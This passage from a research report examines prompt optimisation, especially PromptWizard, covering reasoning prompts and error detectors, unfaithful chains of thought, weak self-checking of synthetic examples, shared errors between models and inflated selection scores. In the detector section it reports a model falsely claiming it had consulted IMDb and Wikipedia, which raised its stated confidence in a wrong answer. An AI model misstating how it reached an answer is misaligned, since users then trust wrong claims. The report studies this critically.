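Δ*R* > *δ*<sub>R</sub> and Δ*F* < −*δ*<sub>F</sub>,

where *δ*<sub>R</sub> and *δ*<sub>F</sub> are the smallest changes that matter, chosen in advance, and everything else stays the same. They reviewed 58 sources and found none that met this standard. Many comparisons involve models that differ in several ways at once, so the question remains open.

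### What happens to hallucination detectors

Errors matter less if a program can catch them before the user sees the answer. Cheng and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning interferes with eight error detectors. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, some prompt the model to state its confidence, and others draw several answers and compare them.

The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than chance. Asking for reasoning lowered the AUROC in 440 of the 768 set-ups, which covered four models, four datasets, three styles of reasoning prompt and two ways of marking the answers.

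That is 57%, and about half would fall by chance if reasoning had no effect. The average harm therefore looks modest, but it varied between methods. A version of SelfCheckGPT that relies on a model's judgement got worse in 68 of its 96 set-ups. EigenScore, which measures how much repeated answers differ, got worse in 48 of 96, about what chance would produce.

Written-out reasoning can make a wrong answer harder to detect from a model's stated confidence. In one example, a model asked for Walter Matthau's first film gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.2. With a reasoning prompt, it wrote that its answer was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, which it hadn't consulted. The answer was still wrong, but the stated confidence rose to 1.0. Asking the model repeatedly did expose the problem, because a few of its answers named the correct film, *The Kentuckian*.

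For most users, the gain in accuracy probably outweighs the loss in error detection. On MMLU, reasoning cut the small Llama model's errors from 19.2 per 100 questions to 8.4, while the AUROC of a simple detector based on word probabilities fell only from 80% to 76%. Without reasoning, a detector would have to catch 56% of the errors to bring them down to 8.4 per 100. The remaining errors are harder to notice, though, and a company that withholds low-confidence answers should choose its threshold again after adding reasoning to a prompt.

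None of the eight detectors uses an outside source. A program that searches the handbook for a supporting passage doesn't depend on how confident the model's answer sounds, so it should be less affected. Cheng and colleagues used instructions to reason but no worked examples, so they didn't directly test prompts like PromptWizard's.

### Are the stated steps the real ones?

A chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds of faithfulness: faithfulness to a source, and faithfulness to the process, which means that the reasoning reflects what determined the answer. A chain can be faithful to its source but not to the process, or the reverse.

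Researchers can test whether a chain of reasoning is faithful to the process that produced the answer by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Reading the chain closely can't settle this. Suppose the leave tool writes that September to December is four months and concludes that the employee has eight days. A researcher replaces "four" with "three" and has the model continue from there. If the model now answers six, the answer depended on that step, but if it still answers eight, something else produced it.

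The evidence suggests that models' answers depend partly on the reasoning they write out. In the 2022 experiments, reasoning helped only when it came before the answer, so the models were using it. But the repeated "Let me think." also improved answers, even though it contained no reasoning steps. In one of Gekhman and colleagues' cases, Gemini gave the wrong year for an inventor's entry into a hall of fame, then the right year once it could reason. The reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run. Gekhman and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Arcuschin and colleagues and by Chen, Benton and colleagues as evidence that reasoning models include steps that don't match how they got the answer.

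In PromptWizard's examples, the model writes each reasoning chain to fit an answer it already has. These chains are fine for teaching a method, but a reader can't learn from them how the model will work out a new answer.

### Models that already reason

The models in PromptWizard's main experiments mostly reason at length only if the prompt leads them to. Many newer models are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, so a prompt that calls for reasoning may add little for them.

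Cheng and colleagues included one such model, a small Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. With its reasoning disabled, it scored 54.6% on MMLU. Three quite different reasoning prompts raised this to 76.5%, 76.9% and 77.4%. The ordinary Llama of the same size was much more sensitive to the choice of prompt, with scores from 85.7% to 94.0%. The exact method in the prompt seems to have hardly mattered for the reasoning model, as long as the prompt allowed it to reason.

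The starting point had reasoning disabled, so the prompts restored something the model would normally do. The experiment doesn't show what the prompts would add to a model that already reasons. The studies by Gekhman, Wang, Niimi and their colleagues, and by Jung and Gonen, don't show this either, because they vary whether or how much a model reasons, not the examples in its prompt.

PromptWizard's 49.5-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how its chains would affect a current reasoning model, and even the 7 points may not carry over. A short chain in an example might also lead the model to shorten its own reasoning, or to copy a method that suits the example better than the new question. Worked examples can still help by showing the form of the answer or a local rule such as the five-day limit. PromptWizard can build prompts with or without chains, so the practical course is to build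 both and compare them on a held-out test.

### When the steps can be checked

Supporters of written reasoning can reply that even imperfect steps give people and programs something to check. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that the chain is a window into the model's behaviour and helps to find where the reasoning went wrong. They had some evidence for this, since 46% of a set of 50 wrong answers to maths problems had chains that were almost right, with a slip such as a miscalculation or one missing step.

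Written-out reasoning can show that an answer is correct even if it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer. If every premise is true and every step follows, the conclusion is correct. A company mainly needs to check the steps rather than find out what caused the answer.

Checking the reasoning requires the whole chain to be visible, but some providers show only a summary or nothing at all. Yu and colleagues note that a summary can help with checking the answer but can't establish what happened in the steps it leaves out.

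The checker also needs a reference to check against. A calculator is enough for arithmetic. For the leave tool, the reference is the handbook, and the written steps show where to look. If the tool wrongly gives an employee a carry-over of seven days, the steps show whether it started from the wrong limit or failed to apply the right one. With only the final number, the checker would have to solve the whole problem again.

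Gekhman and colleagues measured how much such checks could improve accuracy on factual questions. They simulated a system that makes many attempts at each question and keeps only those whose reasoning includes facts, all of them confirmed by web search. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on one dataset and from 56.9% to 59.8% on another. Keeping attempts that stated any facts, true or not, was enough to reach 30.2% and 58.4%. Checking the facts added the remaining 1.1 and 1.4 points but required many extra calls to a model with a search engine.

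A check of the written steps can also miss what the model left out. The leave tool might write that an employee earned eight days and took one, so she can carry over seven. Both premises are true and the subtraction is right, but the steps omit the limit on how many days she can carry over. A checker will find this error only if it searches the handbook for rules that the steps don't mention.

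## Can a language model catch errors in examples it wrote?

Agarwal and colleagues never removed PromptWizard's validation step on its own, and their second ablation, which adds one stage at a time, doesn't isolate it either. The step's effect on accuracy and on the quality of the examples is therefore unknown.

That effect may also be hard to separate from the effect of reasoning. The paper's list of settings combines reasoning and validation in a single entry, with two calls in total. Without reasoning chains the ValidateComponent has much less to check, so the "no reasoning" version may have left it out as well. In that case, validation could account for part of the 49.5 points lost on GSM8K. Users can't easily test this, because Agarwal and colleagues' notes on the code list settings that turn off the reasoning, the persona and the keywords, but none for validation.

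A direct test would take little effort. Someone could have PromptWizard write a few hundred examples, ask people to mark each one as right or wrong, and run the validation call on them. This would measure the share of wrong examples that the check accepts (the false-pass rate) and the share of right examples that it rejects. Comparing the accuracy of prompts built with and without the check would also be useful, but it might miss the effect. Melcer and colleagues found that wrong answers in the training data barely changed a prompt's score, so accuracy might stay the same even if the check removed every bad example.

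*PRIME* (2026) reports an ablation of a different kind of check, a verification procedure in an optimised prompt for algorithmic tasks. Removing the procedure lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 58.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 96.4% to 88.3% for a 120-billion-parameter model. Removing the worked examples lowered accuracy less. But the model follows this procedure while solving a task, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can filter examples.

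### What the published prompts contain

Without a measurement of how well PromptWizard's filter works, the best evidence is the examples that got through it. Agarwal and colleagues print their best prompts for GSM8K, Ethos, PubMedQA and MedQA, and the examples in those prompts presumably passed the validation call.

The five GSM8K examples are all correct, including their steps, but this is weak evidence that the filter works. Although a heading in the paper calls the examples synthesised, the questions appear to be real GSM8K problems. If so, people wrote the answers and the model only had to add the reasoning.

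The PubMedQA prompt is more revealing because the model invented all five abstracts. The question in one example is whether blood glucose is a more reliable marker for diagnosing diabetes than HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. In the invented study, high blood glucose correlates significantly with a diabetes diagnosis and HbA1c does not, so the example's answer is "yes".

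The finding is medically false. An HbA1c of 6.5% or more is an official criterion for diagnosing diabetes, so a high HbA1c and a diagnosis go together almost by definition.

The abstract also contains a logical error that a careful reader could find without knowing any medicine. It describes a study of patients "diagnosed with Diabetes". If every participant has the disease, there is nobody to compare them with, and no measurement can correlate with the diagnosis.

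Two of the other abstracts have similar gaps. In one, patients with influenza improve after taking antiviral drugs, and the reasoning concludes that the drugs work, although most people recover from influenza anyway and the study has no untreated group. The other describes a study of people over 60 who do regular strength training, and reports less osteoporosis "in participants who engaged in regular strength training". As described, all of the participants did this training, so there is no group to compare them with.

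All three answers do match the results as stated, which is all PubMedQA requires. But a model with the HbA1c abstract in its prompt might draw on it when a doctor asks about testing for diabetes. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

The examples are also one-sided. All five PubMedQA answers are "yes", and all three Ethos examples are hate speech, about immigrants, female politicians and transgender people. The Ethos prompt has no example of a harsh comment that isn't hate speech, such as an attack on one politician's voting record, so the examples don't show the model what falls outside the category. The prompt still scored 89.4%, so any bias towards "yes" can't have been extreme. The paper doesn't report how many harmless comments the model wrongly flagged.

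One of the Ethos examples also has a mistake in its reasoning. The instruction defines hate speech as language with "the intent to harm or degrade". The reasoning about immigrants concludes only that the comment could harm or degrade them, which is a weaker condition. A model that copies this step would count more comments as hate speech than the definition does.

### What coherence and relevance leave out

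Agarwal and colleagues give only two criteria for the validation call, coherence and relevance, both in the paper and on the project's web page. Murthy and colleagues describe a similar filter in Promptomatix, meant to ensure the "consistency and relevance" of its synthetic data.

As the carry-over example showed, a checker using such criteria can't detect a false statement that fits the text around it. The checker needs different information for comparison depending on the type of fault.

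| Fault | What the checker needs for comparison |
|---|---|
| A diabetes study with no healthy participants | The example itself |
| HbA1c unrelated to a diabetes diagnosis | Medical guidelines |
| Seven unused days of leave carried over | The company's handbook |
| "Yes" as the answer to every example | The other examples and the dataset |

Only the first of these faults is a failure of coherence, and it still appears in the published prompt. PromptWizard's call covers all the examples at once, so the model could in principle detect that every answer is "yes". But coherence and relevance are properties of single examples, so checking for them doesn't test whether the whole set is balanced.

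A language model can also use its own knowledge to check an example. It may reject the HbA1c abstract because of what it learned about diabetes in training, even if nobody asked it to check the facts. The MedQA examples rely heavily on such knowledge. In one, a man has chest pain and a heart tracing typical of a heart attack, and the answer is to give aspirin and clopidogrel. Only medical knowledge from outside the question supports that choice. When the same model writes and checks the example, it uses the same knowledge both times, so it is likely to repeat any mistake in that knowledge.

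### Asking a model to correct itself

Research on self-checking began mostly with attempts to make models correct their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. They also ran a version in which the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as the two matched.

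| Model and dataset | First answer (%) | After one review (%) | After two reviews (%) | With known answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

When a model reviewed its answers without being given the correct ones, all of these results got worse. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. CommonSenseQA's multiple-choice questions include plausible wrong options, and asking GPT-3.5 to review its answers seems to have led it away from many correct choices.

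Earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to the use of known answers and others to a poor initial prompt. In one writing task, the published gain came from an initial prompt that left out some of the task's requirements. With a better initial prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Validating examples is easier than self-correction in one respect, because the checker only accepts or rejects an example and so can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. A mistaken rejection does little harm as long as the program can write another example. The damage in the table is therefore a poor predictor of a filter's effect. But a filter has to judge whether the model's own reasoning is correct, and Huang and colleagues concluded that models can't do this properly.

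Their main objection to using known answers also doesn't apply here. They pointed out that nobody has the right answer when a model is in use, or there would be no reason to ask. A prompt optimiser has the right answers for its training items and could use them to check examples.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research on self-correction in language models in 2024. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites their survey among the evidence that self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback.

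Newer models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested models on 500 hard versions of GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 26.8% of its mistakes, while a DeepSeek model solved 94% and corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. However, DeepSeek made only about 30 mistakes and corrected five of them, so the difference from GPT-3.5 could easily be chance. Li also found that the models made worse corrections when they were told where the error was.

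However, in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' chains of thought and had the models continue from there. A range of open models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the mistake and sometimes by working around it without mentioning it.

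A planted error is probably easier for a model to catch than one it made itself, because the model wouldn't normally have written it. If a researcher changes 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 to 8 − 3 − 2 = 4 in the pizza example, the model is likely to notice. But a model that left out the two slices for the friend because it misread its own question may well misread it again when it checks the example. A test of PromptWizard's filter should therefore use errors that the model made itself.

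### Models pass their own errors more often

Several studies have since compared how models judge their own answers and those of other models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models solve problems from nine benchmarks and mark solutions as correct or incorrect. They compared how models checked their own solutions, those of models in the same family (such as another size of Llama), and those of models from other families.

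They measured the benefit as "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a checker accepts 65 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 85 accepted answers, 76.5% are correct, so the gain is 6.5 percentage points. A checker that accepts everything would be right 70% of the time, but its gain would be zero.

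Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. More accurate models were better checkers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Across pairs of different models, the more similar their solutions were, the more often the checker accepted a wrong one.

Self-checking helped least with models trained to reason, perhaps because they already check as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by the Qwen3 models and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate validation call to a reasoning model may therefore repeat checks the model has already made.

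The type of task also mattered, with maths and logic problems easier to check than questions that depend on recalled facts. A proposed Sudoku solution takes far less effort to check than to find, but a model that doesn't know a fact can't confirm it either. PromptWizard's filter should therefore work better for GSM8K than for MedQA. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, and today's leading models would rarely get a school arithmetic example wrong, so the findings about recalled facts matter more.

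In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-checking on questions about medical images. They gave the questions to six open models, then asked each model in a fresh conversation whether the proposed answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

That could just mean that the models are lenient. To check, the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote them. They then adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. For a checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers, the lowest and highest ratios would mean accepting about 70% and 90% of its own.

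Jin and colleagues tested whether a model accepts its own errors because seeing its answer sways it. They hid the answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, it repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer. The model therefore seems to accept its errors mostly because it gets something wrong about the question, not because it sees its earlier answer.

Repeating the check didn't help much. Over five rounds, with each verdict used as feedback for the next attempt, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9% and 96.0% of them ended up wrong but accepted. PromptWizard's rounds of critique and rewriting have a similar structure, although they involve text rather than images.

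These models are small (about 4 to 8 billion parameters), and medical images are hard for them. On a sample of general questions, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower. 71% is therefore much too high for a strong model checking school maths. But the preference for their own errors appeared in every model tested, and Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text.

### Errors that different models share

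Lu and colleagues recommend using another company's model as the checker. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

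After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2.2 percentage points more often in the first collection. The difference was 6.6 points in the second, where the adjustment also covered other features such as size. Accuracy mattered more than company, and the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. A team that replaces a weak checker with a strong one may therefore get a more accurate checker whose errors overlap more with those of the model that wrote the examples.

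Kim and colleagues also studied using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they moved exactly together. Earlier research cited in the paper puts the typical range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation must come from events that surprised everyone, but so must some of the correlation among people.

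A vote among many models can fail for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

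A second model can still help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares rough numerical estimates by small models. On one set of questions, errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. On another set, the correlations were 0.733 and 0.368. Using a different model clearly made the errors more independent, though in this study a model from a different family was no more independent than one from the same family.

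The choice of the second model can matter a lot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on graduate-level science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. A team could measure this rate on its own labelled questions before picking a checker, instead of relying on the company's name.

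### How shared errors weaken a filter

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose one model writes 1,000 synthetic examples and gets 100 of them wrong. A second model solves each question and accepts the example if the answers match. The second model also gets 10% wrong, and when both models are wrong, they give the same answer.

Let *e* be the error rate of each model, here 0.1, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The false-pass rate is then

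*e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

The checker passes 10% of the wrong examples when errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and all of them when errors are identical (*ρ* = 1).

| Correlation of errors | Wrong examples passed (of 100) | Right examples rejected (of 900) | Errors among accepted examples (%) | Chance of an error in a five-example prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 41 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 1.2 | 6 |
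| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 6.9 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9 | 9.3 | 39 |

Correlations of 0.6 and 0.9 are close to those found between different small models and within the same model, respectively, on the first set of numerical estimates. The estimates' correlations measure the size of errors rather than whether answers are right or wrong, so they only illustrate the range. Both models in the table are 90% accurate in every row, yet the filter goes from removing most of the errors to removing hardly any as the correlation rises.

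The number of rejections can also mislead. An independent checker rejects 180 of the 1,000 examples, half of them wrongly. If the checker's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the writer's, it rejects only 18. Few rejections could therefore mean either that the writer made few mistakes or that the checker made the same ones.

Real checks may do somewhat better or worse than this. Two models that both fail don't always give the same wrong answer. If they gave the same one 60% of the time, as in the first of Kim and colleagues' collections, then at a correlation of 0.6 the checker would pass 38 wrong examples instead of 64. But PromptWizard's checker is given the proposed answer and its reasoning, and doesn't have to solve the question, so it may accept errors that it wouldn't have made itself.

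### Asking narrower questions

A model can check an example it wrote more effectively if it gets a more specific task than "check this". According to Lu and colleagues, Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala et al., 2024) has a model write fact-checking questions about its own text. The model then answers the questions, and the program can compare those answers with the original.

For the HbA1c example, one such question might be "Do doctors use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes?" Most current models would surely answer yes, which would obviously conflict with the abstract. The model had the knowledge to reject the example, but checking for coherence and relevance didn't require using it. The questions should go into a separate call without the example, so that the invented study can't influence the answers.

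This approach is much less useful for facts the model never learned. A model without the employee handbook can only guess how many unused days of leave an employee can carry over, and it may repeat the guess that led to the faulty example.

In their study of medical images, Jin and colleagues found some evidence that narrow questions help a model catch errors. If a second attempt at a problem disagreed with the accepted answer, they had the model identify the smallest visible difference between the two answers, such as which side of the body a finding was on. In a fresh call, the model then looked only for that detail, without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

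The method improved the results, but three quarters of the wrong answers still passed. It can catch an error only when the two attempts disagree, and the second attempt usually repeated the first one's mistake.

Another way to check an example is to have the model solve the question several times. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of using nine answers from GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Accuracy was 83.0% when copies of the model criticised each other's answers and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine separate answers. For a synthetic maths example, having the model solve the question nine times without seeing the proposed answer may also work better than asking it for a critique, although voting removes only occasional slips and not a mistake that the model makes every time.

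### Checking against something outside the model

A program can check some examples without relying on a model's judgement, and arithmetic is the easiest thing to check. GSM8K's answers mark each calculation in a special notation, and PromptWizard's synthetic pizza example keeps that notation. A short script could recompute each marked calculation and reject the example if any were wrong.

Such a script would still miss a correct calculation of the wrong thing. If the model had forgotten the friend's two slices, it would have written 8 − 3 = 5, which the script would pass because the arithmetic is correct. In a stronger check, a model would turn the question into a small program without seeing the answer, and a computer would run it. The computer would do the sums correctly, but the program and the example could still be based on the same misreading of the question.

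Known answers are a better check where they exist. PromptWizard's users supply training questions with answers, so PromptWizard could keep those questions, have the model write the reasoning without seeing the answer, and discard any reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. DSPy already filters its examples in a similar way. Faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer, but this is much less common than convincing reasoning with a wrong answer would be in unchecked examples. Keeping the real questions may lower accuracy, since real examples did worse than synthetic ones in the GSM8K ablation by Agarwal and colleagues.

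For PubMedQA, an even simpler solution is to choose real examples with a mix of answers, which could avoid both the false study and the one-sidedness. The dataset already contains real abstracts with known answers, including "no" and "maybe", so there is little need to invent any.

To verify facts, the checker needs a source, such as the handbook for the leave tool or current guidelines for a medical prompt. The check then depends on retrieval too. If the search returns an outdated rule, the checker may approve a bad example with more confidence than it would without a source.

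Some systems use specialised software to check a language model's output. *VALID-Mol* (2025) describes a system that designs molecules with a language model and runs chemical checks on them. Its test plan compares the results with and without those checks, a comparison PromptWizard lacks.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports on programs that compare maths answers with an answer key. In one category, a checker rejected 50.0% of answers that were equivalent to the correct one but written differently. In another test, 16.0% of answers that were off by one passed. A wrongly rejected example only has to be replaced, but an accepted error goes into every prompt. Even a simple checking script is worth testing on a few deliberately wrong answers.

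People can also check examples. Promptomatix lets users comment on its synthetic data and suggest changes, which Murthy and colleagues say it uses in the next round of optimisation. But the reader has to know the subject and look for mistakes. The HbA1c abstract appeared in the appendix of a published conference paper.

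## When the score used to choose a prompt is misleading

An optimiser keeps the prompt with the best selection score, so a misleading score can lead it to keep the wrong prompt. The score may be noisy because it comes from too few tasks, or it may measure something other than what the user wants. Testing on more tasks reduces noise but doesn't correct the second problem.

### Nine instructions and five questions

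PromptWizard's first stage compares nine candidate instructions on five training items. Suppose all nine have a true accuracy of 80%, and each answers five items of its own. The chance that a given instruction gets all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one of the nine does so is

1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)⁹ ≈ 97%.

The winning prompt therefore scores about 99% on average, although its true accuracy is 80%. Each score is accurate on average, but the program picks the highest, which is usually the luckiest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

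A test this small is also poor at finding a better instruction. If one of the nine instructions had a true accuracy of 90% and the rest 80%, the program would pick the better one about 20% of the time, compared with 11% if it chose at random.

These figures assume that the nine scores are independent. In practice the candidates probably answer the same items, so their scores rise and fall together and the winner's score is less inflated. Agarwal and colleagues also write that the scoring uses several mini-batches. If each candidate answered three batches of five, the winner's average score would be about 94%, still 14 points too high.

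These flaws in the selection score affect which instruction PromptWizard chooses, and they would mislead a user who took the score as an estimate of accuracy. They do not inflate PromptWizard's published results, which come from separate test sets.

### How much selection scores overstate

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much of a winner's lead is real. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies, and *e* the standard deviation of the chance error in each score. The scores then have a standard deviation of

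*σ* = √(*s*² + *e*²).

On average, the best of four candidate prompts scores 1.03 × *σ* above the group's mean, and the best of sixteen scores 1.77 × *σ* above it, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores. Only a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of that lead reflects a difference in true scores, where *s* is the standard deviation of the true scores and *e* is that of the measurement error.

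Suppose four rewrites of a prompt have accuracies of around 80%, with a true spread of 2 points. With 100 test questions, the chance error in each score is about 4 points, so the top-scoring rewrite appears 4.6 points better than average but is really only 0.9 points better. With 16 questions, the chance error is 10 points, and the top-scoring rewrite appears 10.5 points better but is really only 0.4 points better.

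Hu and Tang measured how much the score used to choose a prompt overstates accuracy by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of tasks. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out tasks when the selection set had 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

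They found similar inflation in GEPA's validation scores on TREC (sorting questions by the type of answer they need), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries by topic) and GSM8K.

| Task | Starting prompt | Validation tasks | Gain in validation score (points) | Gain on held-out tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Basic | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | Basic | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | Basic | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
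| TREC | Already optimised | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77 | Already optimised | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| TREC | Already optimised | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77 | Already optimised | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A gain of 25 percentage points on 16 tasks is only four more correct answers, and a program that tries dozens of prompts can easily find one that does that much better by luck. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so they aren't inflated in this way.

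A hundred tasks can be too few when the real gain is small. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA chose the best of nine prompts on 100 HotpotQA tasks and gained 1.3 points on validation. If none of the nine had been a real improvement, luck alone would typically have produced a gain of 2.6 points.

Most of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's loops made the prompt worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later versions were improvements, depending on the model and task. Using a stronger model to write them made little difference. This is a reason to worry about PromptWizard's last rewrites, which the program never scores. Unlike these loops, PromptWizard writes a critique before each rewrite, so its rewrites may be better.

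Hu and Tang tried several rules that required stronger evidence before accepting a rewrite, but none beat keeping the prompt with the best score over a whole run. Requiring a statistically significant lead on 16 tasks reduced the real improvement on TREC by 7 to 12 points, because the program rejected good rewrites along with bad ones.

Using more selection tasks raised one small model's real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it didn't help on GSM8K and gave no measurable improvement in GEPA. Each comparison takes more compute with a larger set, so a fixed budget covers fewer candidates.

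Measuring a prompt's gain without bias is easier than choosing a better prompt. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting prompt and the current one on tasks that the program never uses for selection. With 64 such tasks, this took a tenth of the compute that the loop used and removed the average bias. A single estimate was still typically wrong by about 6 points, and they calculate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks. The company with 40 past questions about leave could detect a large gain or a large loss, but not a gain of 3 points.

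### Right answers that turn wrong

An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. A prompt that corrects ten wrong answers but makes eight correct ones wrong has the same net gain as a prompt that corrects two and makes none wrong.

Mitra and Mahmud used an optimiser that shows the rewriting model which answers its last edit corrected or broke. The average gain was 7.9 points on validation tasks and 5.2 points on held-out tasks. Part of this gap may come from overfitting rather than luck in selection, since the optimiser used the validation tasks for feedback as well as to choose prompts.

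The gap was largest on a legal task, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay. With GPT-4.1 mini, the optimised prompt raised the validation score from 76% to 96%. On the test, it raised the number of right answers from 35 to 36 out of 49, correcting seven wrong answers but getting six wrong that had been right before.

On 393 questions from six MMLU subjects, GPT-4o-mini corrected 31 answers but made 23 new mistakes, for a net gain of eight. On a privacy task, however, GPT-4.1 mini corrected ten answers and made no new mistakes.

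Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, but this seems to explain only a small share of the results that change when a prompt is optimised. When Mitra and Mahmud ran the same prompt twice on 42 test tasks, one result differed. An optimised prompt changed ten results on the same tasks.

On the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini, the report of broken answers reduced the number of training tasks that changed between right and wrong from 5.2 to 3.1 per round. Test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without the report, even though the validation score rose in both cases.

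A company can find the answers a new prompt broke at no extra cost by comparing the old and new results question by question. For the leave tool, it should also look at how each of those answers went wrong. A new prompt might correct two sums about part-year leave but replace one correct answer, "the handbook has no rule on this", with an invented rule. The new prompt would score one point higher, but the company might reasonably prefer the old one.

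### Prompts that fit one set of tasks

A held-out test normally comes from the same source as the training tasks, so it can't show how a prompt works on a different kind of task. If the company's 40 past questions all date from the spring, a test on half of them won't show how the tool handles questions about carry-over in December.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, argue that optimised prompts often fail on new kinds of task because they accumulate narrow rules. Their example is a prompt for counting objects. "List each item before giving the total" helps with every question, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" helps only when there are tomatoes. An optimiser that reacts to single failures tends to add rules like the one about tomatoes. The researchers describe the problem as

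prompt length × (1 − average scope of its rules),

where scope is the share of inputs to which a rule applies. Their optimiser, TextReg, doesn't calculate this number. It filters out feedback that concerns only one case, checks whether each edit has made the prompt longer or narrower, and asks the rewriting model to shorten or generalise where necessary.

The researchers optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also tested prompts optimised on GSM8K on two other sets of arithmetic problems. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model, prompts from an earlier optimiser, REVOLVE, did worse than a plain request for step-by-step reasoning on all six test sets. On deduction puzzles with five objects, the plain request scored 57.0% and REVOLVE's prompts averaged 43.4%.

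Phi-3.5 is the most unfavourable case. A different model, Qwen2.5, had answered the training tasks, so the loss could come from the change of model as well as the change of task. With Llama 3.1, optimised prompts beat the plain request by a wide margin on puzzles about tracking objects. TextReg's prompts did better than the plain request on most tests, but with Phi-3.5 they still scored about 2 points below it on the two arithmetic sets.

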